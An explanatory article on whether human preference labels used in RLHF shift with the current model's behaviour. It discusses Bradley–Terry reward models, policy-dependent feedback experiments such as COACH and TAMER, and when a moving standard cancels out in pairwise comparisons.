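# Are human preference labels for language models relative to the current model?

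## What is a preference label, and what could it be relative to?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators, usually paid professionals, read two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any single response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The idea comes from economics, where revealed preference theory infers what people want from what they choose. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising the method's present form.

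A preference label records which of two responses an annotator preferred and sometimes how clearly. Researchers call the model in training a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. RLHF ordinarily assumes that the label depends only on the two texts and the person reading them. But people who train simpler learners, such as a virtual dog in one experiment, judge an action partly against how the learner has been behaving. If annotators of language models do the same, the label also depends on the current policy, and the same two texts could get a different label a few months later as the policy changes.

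### One label, from prompt to policy

Suppose a prompt asks how to keep basil alive indoors, and the policy samples two responses. The short one correctly says, in a single sentence, to put the pot in a sunny window and water it when the soil feels dry. The long one has five paragraphs on light, drainage and pruning. Nearly all of it is useful, but it recommends a cold windowsill, which is bad for basil. The annotator prefers the long one.

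Annotators may grade how much better one response is, as well as choose a winner. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from one response being much better, through a tie, to the other being much better. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but the developers reduced each grade to a winner and a loser before they trained the reward model.

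The reward model takes the prompt *x* and one response *y* and returns a number, r(x, y). To connect two such numbers with one choice, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write in this form:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead gives a probability close to one. Say the reward model currently scores the long basil answer at 1.2 and the short one at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that an annotator picks the long answer. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a loss:

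loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Because the annotator picked the long answer, the loss is 0.37; it would have been 1.17 if they had picked the short one. Each update raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice, here 0.31.

Both formulas use only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score for the basil prompt changes neither the predicted choice nor the loss. A score of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

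Next comes the policy update. The policy π trains to maximise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the version that existed before this stage:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. With β at 0.4, a reward lead of 0.8 multiplies the odds of the long answer against the short one by about 7.4. One annotator's taste for detail has little effect by itself, but the same taste across thousands of prompts produces a policy that writes long answers.

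The new policy then produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the scores become unreliable for the kinds of responses the policy is moving towards. Casper and colleagues explain that developers usually deal with this by gathering fresh labels after a certain amount of policy training. Each checkpoint, or policy version, therefore supplies the pairs for another round of labelling. Lambert calls such labels "on-policy" in a loose sense, since the pairs come from the current family of models but not always from the latest checkpoint.

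In 2022 this procedure, preceded by training on human-written demonstrations, was the entire standard recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. It is now one component among several. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe how open recipes in 2024 added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right, so no comparison is needed. DeepSeek's R1 made that method central in 2025, and in 2026 several developers began to train a set of specialist models and merge them into one. AI feedback, in which another language model compares the responses, has also replaced some of the human labelling. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown, and many new teams skip human data because of the trouble and the cost,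 which is about $500,000 for a small contract. Human comparisons have not disappeared, though. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still calls RLHF the dominant method for aligning language models, and Lambert considers preference data hard to replace because nobody can write human preferences down as a precise formula.

### Value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for judging an action against a learner's usual behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, set out the standard definitions:

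- The value V^π(s) is the total future reward to expect from situation *s* if the learner follows policy π, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.
- The action-value Q^π(s, a) is the total to expect if the learner first takes action *a* and follows π from then on.
- The advantage is the difference between them, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). It measures how much better the action is than what the policy would achieve on average from the same situation.

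V is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. If a prompt counts as the situation and a whole response as the action, nothing follows the action, so Q is the worth of the response. Here are three possible answers to the basil question, with invented values, under an early policy that mostly gives vague answers and a later one that mostly gives thorough ones.

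| Answer | Q | Early probability | Early advantage | Later probability | Later advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2 | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0.1 | −4.8 |
| Short and correct | 5 | 0.2 | +1.8 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Complete and correct | 8 | 0.1 | +4.8 | 0.7 | +1.2 |

The early policy has a value of 3.2 and the later one a value of 6.8. The short answer is worth 5 under both policies, but its advantage falls from +1.8 to −1.8 because the later policy is better. A policy that always gave the complete answer would have a value of 8, and that answer's advantage would be zero.

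Under any policy, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. For *Early*, the weighted advantages are −0.84, 0.36 and 0.48, which sum to zero. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that an algorithm which learns from advantage-like feedback converges. MacGlashan and colleagues hold that the advantage is a good model of how people give feedback to a learner they are watching. In their view, people praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it once the learner can do better.

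### Four meanings of "relative"

Every preference label is relative to the other response in the pair. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and an annotator can usefully rank two answers that are both wrong. For example, the short basil answer is preferred to the vague one but not to the complete one. This is no reason to expect the label for a fixed pair to change, because the pair includes both responses.

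Labels may also be relative to a standard that is not on the screen. Some of these standards are fixed, such as the written policy that an annotator can follow when asked "Which best fits company policy?", one of the wordings that Coyne discusses. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that people measure what happened against the best that could have happened, and the best possible basil answer does not depend on which checkpoint is running. But the current policy's typical response is a standard that changes with every round of training. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, makes the same distinction between policy-independent and policy-dependent models of human feedback. In the policy-dependent models, a trainer may reward a small improvement generously and stop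 once the learner makes it a habit. A changing standard can change the label for a fixed pair, but both responses are judged against the same standard, so whether the label changes depends on how the standard enters the comparison.

Whether such a change would be a mistake depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers, annotators who supply evidence, and annotators who have some authority of their own to decide how a system should behave. If a stand-in's labels drift with the policy, the stand-in is in error unless the designers' view has drifted too, but annotators with authority to decide could reasonably ask more of a better model.

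Preference data also depends on the policy that produced the pairs, because annotators can compare only the responses they receive. If the reward model overrates length, for example, the policy writes longer answers, and the next round's pairs contain more of them. Features that the reward model underrates drop out of the data, so annotators lose the chance to correct the error. Casper and colleagues describe this feedback loop, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends repeated data collection to address the related problem of policies that produce unfamiliar outputs. The dataset as a whole is therefore relative to the policy, although the label on any one pair need not be.

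Finally, a judgement on an unfinished text can depend on who will finish it. An answer that breaks off after "Basil needs three things:" is promising if a competent writer takes over and worthless if the list turns out to be wrong. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* describes evaluators who prefer one of two partial solutions because they expect it to continue well, and who may reverse their choice when they expect it to continue badly. The definition of Q^π allows for this, since π chooses every action after the first. A change of policy can therefore change the label for a fixed pair of fragments even if the annotator's standard stays the same. This can also happen with replies in the middle of a conversation, but not with two complete answers to a one-off question, because nothing follows them.

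### Changed samples and changed standard

Suppose annotators label basil answers in spring, when the policy's answers are mostly vague, and again in autumn, when they are mostly thorough. In spring they compare a vague answer with a short one and choose the short one. In autumn they compare the same short answer with a complete one and choose the complete one. The annotators need not have become stricter for the short answer to win in spring and lose in autumn, since they would have given the same two labels in either season. This is a case of *changed samples*, in which the new policy version changes which pairs the annotators see but not how they label each pair. A single set of scores, such as 2 for the vague answer, 5 for the short one and 8 for the complete one, accounts for all of the labels.

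In the first pair, the annotator chose the long answer with the cold windowsill over the short correct one in spring, because so much detail was a welcome change from the usual vagueness. Suppose the annotator sees the same two texts in autumn, when long, detailed answers are routine and normally free of errors. The bad advice about the windowsill now stands out, so the annotator picks the short answer. That would be a *changed standard*, because the label reverses while the prompt and responses stay the same. If each response had one fixed score, the scores could not match both labels.

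In the usual mathematical description of RLHF, the policy affects labels only by changing the samples. In the version in Casper and colleagues' survey, the policy generates an example, and the label is then a function of the human, the example and random noise. If the human's standard changed with the policy, the label would also depend on the policy directly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can depend on context outside the example, but they are discussing human preferences in general and do not single out the current policy.

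The noise term makes a changed standard hard to detect. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates from three well-known RLHF projects, ranging from 63% to 77%, both between pairs of annotators and between annotators and researchers. A single reversed label on the basil pair is therefore weak evidence of a changed standard, since a different annotator, a tired annotator or revised instructions could also produce it. Good evidence would need comparable annotators to label many pairs twice, under the same instructions, with only the current policy different. A project that draws fresh pairs from each new policy version and never relabels old ones does not make that comparison.

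## Do people training an interactive learner judge it against its current behaviour?

MacGlashan and colleagues came close to making such a comparison. They asked participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing any green squares.

### The virtual dog

The dog could behave in three ways. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, and a "good" dog took the shortest route around them. An "alright" dog also avoided the green squares but took longer than necessary, going left, then up, then to the goal. Before training started, the researchers showed participants examples of each behaviour. They also told each participant that earlier training had made their dog bad, alright or good.

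After every step, the participant set a slider with labels for praise and treats at one end and for scolding and a mild electric shock at the other. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50, with zero for "Do Nothing".

Each participant trained the dog for three episodes from the same starting square. The feedback had no effect on the dog, because the researchers had scripted its path. In the first two episodes, the dog took a bad route for one group of participants, an alright route for another and a good route for the rest. In the third episode, it took the alright route for everyone, and the researchers compared how the groups rated its first step. If people rate a step purely on its quality, the groups should have given similar ratings.

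| First two episodes | Advantage of the "alright" step | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | About zero | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

The ratings differed across the groups (p < 0.01 on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by the rank order of their answers). In pairwise tests, ratings from participants whose dog had been bad differed from those of each other group (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons). Ratings did not differ significantly between participants whose dog had been alright and those whose dog had been good.

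The researchers also tested whether each group's ratings differed from zero. The evidence that people praised the improved dog is weaker than the evidence that they rated it higher than the other groups did. The one-sided test for this group gave Z = 1.71, which is significant at the 5% level but would not have been in a two-sided test. Half of the group gave a rating of 24 or more, yet the mean was only 9.8, so the other half must have averaged below zero. People evidently disagreed about whether a partial improvement deserves a treat. The paper's text does not give the number of participants, but the means, standard deviations and test statistics suggest very roughly 15 to 20 in each group.

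### How well does the advantage fit?

The experiment is better evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current policy than that it follows the advantage. When a dog that has always taken the alright route takes it again, the advantage of the step is about zero. Participants still punished the step, giving it average feedback of −18.3, which is significantly different from zero (two-sided test, p < 0.01). The advantage should be lowest for a dog that had been good, since the same step is then a clear decline. But participants who trained that dog punished the step slightly less than those who trained the alright dog, although the difference could be chance. The researchers had made a weaker prediction, which the results supported, that feedback would be more positive after bad behaviour than after alright or good behaviour.

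A mixture of standards would fit the mean ratings better. Suppose trainers compare each step with the best route, which never changes, and give extra credit if the dog has improved. They would then rate the alright step negatively if their dog was already alright or good, and higher if it had been bad.

Another possible explanation is that participants rated the alright dog harshly out of frustration, because it followed a scripted path regardless of their feedback. They had probably punished its detour twice already, and then saw the dog take it again. By contrast, the bad dog appeared to have responded to scolding, and the good dog had made only one mistake. If this explanation is right, people judge whether the learner is responding to their feedback, which is narrower than judging an action against the policy's average.

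The experiment varied what participants were told about the dog together with what they saw it do, so the results cannot show how much people pick up from behaviour alone. Someone who reads that a dog is bad may judge it by a lower standard before seeing it act. The ratings would still be relative to a belief about the learner. In a later paper, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues likewise hold that how people use rewards and punishments to teach depends on their expectations about the learner.

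### Three training strategies

The case for the advantage also rests on the way professionals train animals and people. MacGlashan and colleagues take three strategies from behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that studies how consequences change behaviour:

- **Diminishing returns:** the trainer gives less and less praise for a good action as the learner adopts it.
- **Differential feedback:** the trainer gives stronger feedback for larger improvements or deteriorations.
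- **Policy shaping:** the trainer rewards a mediocre action while it is an improvement, and punishes it after the learner has moved on.

Feedback equal to the advantage has all of these properties. Differential feedback follows from the definition of advantage, and diminishing returns follow because an action's advantage shrinks towards zero as the policy approaches always choosing it.

Policy shaping follows because the advantage of a mediocre action goes from positive to negative as the policy improves, as it did for the short basil answer. MacGlashan and colleagues show this with three actions, where a₁ is the worst, a₂ the second best and a₃ the best. While the learner almost always picks a₁, the advantage of a₂ is about Q(a₂) − Q(a₁), which is positive. Once the learner almost always picks a₃, the advantage of a₂ is about Q(a₂) − Q(a₃), which is negative.

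These strategies have practical advantages. A trainer who tapers praise has less work and need not declare when training ends. Stronger feedback for bigger changes shows the learner which changes matter most, and shaping shows it how to improve even when its behaviour is far from ideal. However, behaviour analysts have to teach trainers these strategies. The strategies' usefulness is a reason to build learners that can handle them, but it is weak evidence that untrained people use them.

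### COACH and its update rule

MacGlashan and colleagues built such a learner and named it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor–critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second component that estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person. If the learner takes action *a* in situation *s* and the person gives feedback *f*, the policy's parameters θ change by

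Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely, and α sets the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often than rare ones.

Averaging the update over the actions the policy might take in a situation shows why this converges. Each action occurs with probability π(s, a), which cancels the division and leaves the sum of ∇π(s, a) · f(s, a) over all actions. If *f* equals Q^π, the policy gradient theorem shows that this sum, averaged over the situations the policy visits, points in the direction that increases total expected reward.

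Subtracting V^π(s) from the feedback turns Q^π into the advantage without changing the average update. The action probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and the subtracted term adds nothing on average. The same holds for any other quantity that depends on the situation but not on the action. Repeated small steps therefore take the policy to a local optimum, where no small change in the parameters would improve it.

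The proof assumes that the trainer's feedback matches Q^π or the advantage on average. But a trainer cannot see the learner's policy directly and has to estimate it from behaviour. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer when they watch a learner without being able to intervene. Nine participants thought aloud while watching videos of a learner crossing a frozen lake in a simple grid game. Almost half of their 264 statements were about its goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions or how it learned. Some of the inferences were wrong. For example, observers could conclude that the learner was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. A second study, with 34 people and two simulated robots, found the same broad themes. So people readily form a picture of a learner, but feedback relative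 to that picture equals the advantage only if the picture is accurate.

### TAMER and the robot that unlearned

In an older algorithm, *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), the learner instead predicts how much reward a person would give for each possible action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. Each new rating moves the prediction for that action closer to the rating. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already allowed for the action's long-term consequences, so the learner uses only the immediate rating. A program trained this way learned to clear an average of about 66 lines of Tetris by its third game.

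TAMER's predictions take the situation and the action as inputs, but not the current policy. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* therefore classes TAMER as policy-independent and interprets its predictions as values under a fixed, ideal policy. Knox and Stone nevertheless wrote that trainers expect more as performance improves, and they called human reward functions "moving targets". Their remedy was to update the predictions continually and give recent ratings more weight. This lets TAMER follow a changing standard by overwriting what it learned under the old one, but it cannot represent why the standard changed.

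MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which this goes wrong. They used TAMER to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first used many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal, to teach it to stay, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one more reward for staying, it drove forward.

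A trainer who tapers praise can damage a TAMER learner's behaviour while intending to encourage it. Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 10 for staying and 8 for moving forward. The trainer, who now takes staying for granted, gives it a reward of only 1. The prediction for staying falls, perhaps to 7, so moving forward now has the higher prediction. With COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action, even if it is much smaller than earlier praise.

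COACH also learned all five behaviours the researchers tried to teach the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that required combining earlier lessons. One of the researchers trained the robot, deliberately using diminishing returns and differential feedback, so the comparison shows what the algorithms can do with such feedback but is little evidence of what feedback ordinary people give.

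In a separate comparison, the researchers simulated the trainer on a small grid and ran each algorithm 99 times. When the simulated feedback equalled the advantage, which is the feedback COACH was designed for, COACH did best. TAMER's median run caught up after about ten episodes, but 29% of its runs did not improve within 100 episodes. When the feedback depended only on the quality of the action, which is what TAMER was designed for, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

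*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* complicates this contrast. It examines three types of feedback: the immediate reward for an action, whether the action matches the trainer's target policy, and the advantage. The original COACH can learn a poor policy from the first two because it doesn't account for how heavily the task discounts later rewards. For example, if going left yields about 4 points now and 10 later, while going right yields 10 now, left is better only if a later point is worth more than 0.6 of a present one. COACH would go left regardless.

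The paper's modified version, E-COACH, weights each update by the discount and converges under all three types of feedback. It credits each piece of feedback to earlier actions as well as the latest one. This still works with advantage feedback because the expected advantage of every future action is zero under the policy that chooses it, so on average each action is credited only with its own advantage.

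The same paper found that TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback in a grid task, but it also gives a reason why TAMER might cope. Choosing the action with the highest current advantage is a sound strategy if the learner can keep up with the changing feedback. Policy-dependent feedback therefore does not always prevent a learner that assumes fixed feedback from learning. The convergence results also imply that we cannot tell from successful training with E-COACH which type of feedback a person was giving.

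### Do trainers just get tired?

Earlier studies, including *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), had observed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Diminishing returns would produce this decline, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue would too. The dog experiment avoids this problem because every participant rated the crucial step at the same point in a short session. Fatigue might make people leave the slider at zero, but it does not explain why one group tended to praise a step that the others punished.

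The evidence from longer sessions is harder to interpret. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images. The extended version, Deep COACH, learned to find a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in the video game Minecraft. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred pieces of feedback. Feedback declined as the learner improved, which Arumugam and colleagues took as a sign of policy dependence.

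On the block-finding task, however, most of the feedback was negative and came early. A learner that makes fewer mistakes gets punished less, even if the trainer would punish any given mistake exactly as before. In the terms used for preference labels, this is a change in the samples, not in the standard. The disappearance of praise for correct behaviour is better evidence of a changed standard, although a tired trainer would also stop praising. On the patrol task, feedback rose again when the learner temporarily forgot what it had learned, so the trainers still had the energy to respond. But these trainers were two of the researchers, and they knew how the algorithm worked.

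Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, tested more directly whether trainers resume giving feedback when the learner behaves worse. They had students train a TAMER learner to play Tetris. For one group of 30, the learner chose worse moves whenever the trainer's feedback became less frequent. For another 30, it chose worse moves on a schedule copied from another trainer's session, and for the remaining 19 it always chose the move it predicted would earn the most reward. Feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. In a comparison limited to the 36 trainers whose learners had become reasonably good, the first group gave somewhat more feedback than the third, at a marginal p < 0.1. This hints that trainers give less feedback because the learner is doing well and will give more if it gets worse, but the effect is weak and appears only in a subset selected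 after the fact.

*Pref-GUIDE (2025)*, which studies continuous ratings, proposes that people early on reward a learner for trying and later expect it to reach the goal. To check this, the researchers used an image model to place similar stretches of behaviour close together on a plot and coloured each point by its rating. In tasks that required longer planning and exploration, similar stretches had different ratings. A shift in expectations would produce this, but so would careless rating or differences in behaviour that mattered to the trainer but that the image model did not capture.

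Surveys of human feedback nevertheless treat the dependence as a general feature. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning (2024)* lists "model dependency" among the properties of feedback, and *RLHF-Blender (2023)* lists "progress-dependency", meaning feedback quality can vary with the phase of training. The dog experiment is still the clearest demonstration, because it holds the action constant and varies the learner's history.

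### From dog trainers to annotators

The dog's trainers rated one step at a time on a scale with a meaningful zero. Some annotators of language models also judge one response at a time, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* includes yes-or-no verdicts on single responses among the usual formats. An annotator who comes to expect more from a model could begin to answer "no" to a response that used to pass. But a preference label comes from a comparison, which has no zero point that could shift as expectations rise. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* says researchers generally accept that comparisons are more stable than absolute ratings, since each option serves as a reference for the other. An annotator who becomes equally strict about both responses may still prefer the same one.

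The dog also started every episode on the same square, so trainers could learn its habits there from two episodes. An annotator might compare two answers about basil, then two about tax forms, and never return to basil, so they have little basis for knowing how well the policy usually answers either prompt, which is what V^π measures. They could treat the two responses on the screen as a small sample, or form a general impression of how long, careful or accurate the model's answers tend to be. Such a standard could still shift over time, but it would be much cruder than the one the advantage requires.

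Language model annotators also see little of the learner. Participants in the dog experiment had a description of their dog and watched it move, whereas an annotator can compare two texts without knowing which policy version wrote them. Researchers sometimes conceal the source deliberately. *MA-RLHF (2024)* shuffled the order of responses from two training methods so that annotators could not guess which was which, although this was to evaluate trained models, not to collect labels for training. In RLHF, the labels first train a reward model, which is then used to update the policy, so annotators do not see whether their last judgement changed the model's behaviour. If frustration with an unresponsive dog explains some of the harsh ratings, that part of the effect should be weaker for language models. Annotators who work on the same project for months could still notice the answers improving.

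Finally, annotators normally aren't trying to teach. A dog trainer may reward a step they know is mediocre to encourage the dog in the right direction. An annotator who has to say which response is better has no such reason to favour the worse one. This is especially clear for two of the roles that Coyne describes, standing in for the designers and supplying evidence, because encouragement would misreport what the designers want or what the annotator believes.

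However, the intention to teach may matter less than one would expect. In another Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 people that the learner was learning from their feedback and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording. The researchers found no clear difference in how often the two groups gave feedback or how well their learners performed, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by more than four to one on both measures. They did not test whether either group rated the same move differently as the player improved. The second group also believed that the recording showed a learner, so they had a reason to expect progress, which people comparing unrelated pairs of texts do not have.

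## Does a moving standard cancel out when two responses are compared?

If an annotator becomes stricter about both responses in a pair, the effect on their choice depends on how they apply the standard. In the simplest case, they subtract the same standard from the worth of each response, so it cancels out and does not affect their choice.

### Subtracting the same standard twice

Let u(x, y) be how good the annotator thinks a finished response *y* is as an answer to prompt *x*. Let b(x, π) be what they have come to expect from the current policy π on that prompt. They score the response at u(x, y) − b(x, π). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that they prefer y₁ to y₂ is

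P = σ([u(x, y₁) − b(x, π)] − [u(x, y₂) − b(x, π)]) = σ(u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂))

The standard *b* cancels, so the chance is the same for every policy. Suppose y₁ is worth 2 and y₂ is worth 1, and the standard rises from 0 to 3 as the policy improves. Suppose too that an annotator rating responses one at a time accepts any that score above zero.

| Standard | Score of y₁ | Score of y₂ | Accept y₁? | Accept y₂? | Chance of preferring y₁ |
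|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes | σ(1) = 73% |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | No | No | σ(1) = 73% |

Rising expectations flip both yes-or-no ratings but don't change which response the person prefers, so the ratings depend on the current policy and the preference labels do not. This is the main reason the virtual dog experiment, in which people rated single steps, does not settle the question for language models.

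If *u* is the action-value Q and *b* is the policy's value V, the score is the advantage. In the basil table, the complete answer's advantage exceeds the short answer's by 3 under both the early policy (4.8 − 1.8) and the later one (1.2 − (−1.8)). Annotators who judged finished answers exactly by their advantage would therefore make the same choices as annotators with a fixed standard. The baseline cancels in every comparison label, whereas in COACH it cancels only on average over the learner's actions.

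The standard does not have to be accurate, either. Even a rough idea of how well the policy usually answers cancels completely if annotators apply it equally to both responses. The same is true of a bad mood that makes them judge both responses more harshly.

Exam researchers have long used this property. Pollitt and Elliott (2003), in *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system*, describe how examiners stopped judging scripts against an internal standard and began to compare one script directly with another, a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, explain that a harsh judge and a lenient one can agree because only the difference in quality between the pieces of work matters, not where a judge would place each on a scale. They add that the judges must use shared criteria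 to perceive these differences.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same choices, so preference labels can't distinguish them. They also lead to the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) to every reward multiplies each response's e^(r/β) by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If annotators only subtract a standard from each response's reward, a change in that standard between policy versions is also an f(x), so one reward function fits their labels from every version.

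The algorithm that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, DPO, depends on this cancellation. It trains the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, by rewriting the reward as

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and there are far too many to add up. But Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so DPO doesn't have to compute it.

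Graded preference strengths are also unaffected by a shift that applies equally to both responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) presents a method for learning from these strengths, and its analysis treats each one as the difference between two utilities, so adding the same constant to both utilities does not change it.

A similar result holds if people measure a response against the best possible outcome instead of the current policy. In the regret model that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, a person judges a stretch of behaviour by how much it loses compared with optimal behaviour:

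regret = V*(start) − (reward collected + V*(end))

Here V* is the value under an optimal policy. Two responses to the same prompt share a starting point, so V*(start) cancels. If both responses are finished, V*(end) is zero for each. If there are also no chance events along the way, the comparison depends only on the reward each response collected, and the regret model predicts the same choices as the ordinary model. If the responses are unfinished, V*(end) remains and can differ between them.

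### One scale of quality, with gains and losses

People may do something less tidy than subtract. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain choices under risk, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, apply the theory to language models. They give the standard formula for how much an outcome matters when it lies a distance *z* from the reference point:

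v(z) = z^0.88 for gains, and v(z) = −2.25 · (−z)^0.88 for losses

The numbers in this formula are medians from experiments in which people valued monetary gambles. Suppose an annotator applies the formula to z = u − b, a response's value minus the standard, for the same two responses worth 2 and 1, and calls a lead below 0.9 a tie and a lead above 2 "much better".

| Standard | Lead of y₁ over y₂ | Chance of preferring y₁ | Grade |
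|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 70% | Tie |
| 1 | 1.00 | 73% | Better |
| 2 | 2.25 | 90% | Much better |
| 3 | 1.89 | 87% | Better |

Whatever the exact formula, if *v* always increases, the response with the higher *u* also has the higher *v*, regardless of the number the annotator subtracted first. The better response is therefore always more likely to be preferred. With one overall scale of quality and one shared standard, a change of policy cannot reverse the order of two finished responses. It can change how often the better one wins, whether the annotator records a tie, and how strong a preference they report. The better response wins most often when the standard falls between the two responses or close to them, because then one is acceptable and the other is a disappointment. If *v* flattens out far from the standard, two responses that are both much better or both much worse than usual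 will look nearly alike.

Developers who discard the grades and keep only the winner remove some of this variation, but the choice rates still differ, and the reward model is fitted to those rates. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows how this can matter even when the majority is right about every pair. Three responses are worth 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily notice the difference between the middle response and the worst, but barely notice how the best differs from either. The observed log-odds are ε for best over middle, ε for best over worst and 5ε for middle over worst, for a small ε. Because the middle response beats the worst so much more reliably, the Bradley–Terry fit scores it about 3.3ε above the worst and the best response only 2.7ε above. The fit therefore ranks the middle response first, although the majority chose the better response in every pair. Uneven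 attention causes the error in Xing's example, but a standard that changed the choice rates for only some pairs could have the same effect.

KTO trains on yes-or-no verdicts on single responses, so it cannot rely on cancellation. It sets the reference point at the policy's average divergence from the reference model, on the assumption that people judge a response in relation to everything the policy might have produced. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test this assumption on annotators. Removing the reference point lowered one trained model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5 to 49.5, but this result concerns the loss function and does not show how people judge responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that two reward functions can predict identical preferences and still imply different values once the reference point is fixed, so preference labels alone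 cannot show whether an annotator was pleased with both responses or with neither.

### Two criteria and a preference that flips

A single scale of quality is a strong assumption, because annotators usually have to weigh several things, such as accuracy and brevity. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended reference points to ordinary consumer choices without uncertainty, where the options differ in more than one respect. They cite much experimental evidence that changing the reference point often reverses a preference, and they explain this by assuming that disadvantages relative to the reference point count for more than advantages.

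Suppose response A scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, and response B scores 1 for accuracy and 3 for brevity. The annotator compares each response with the current model's typical response on each criterion, weighting shortfalls twice as heavily as advantages.

| Current model's typical response | Value of A | Value of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 3, brevity 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −4 + 2 = −2 | A leads by 2 |
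| Accuracy 1, brevity 3 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | B leads by 2 |

The Bradley–Terry model gives a response with a lead of 2 an 88% chance of winning. An annotator comparing these two texts will choose A 88% of the time when the current model is accurate but wordy, and 12% of the time when it is brief but careless. The texts, the annotator and the instructions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from a changed standard.

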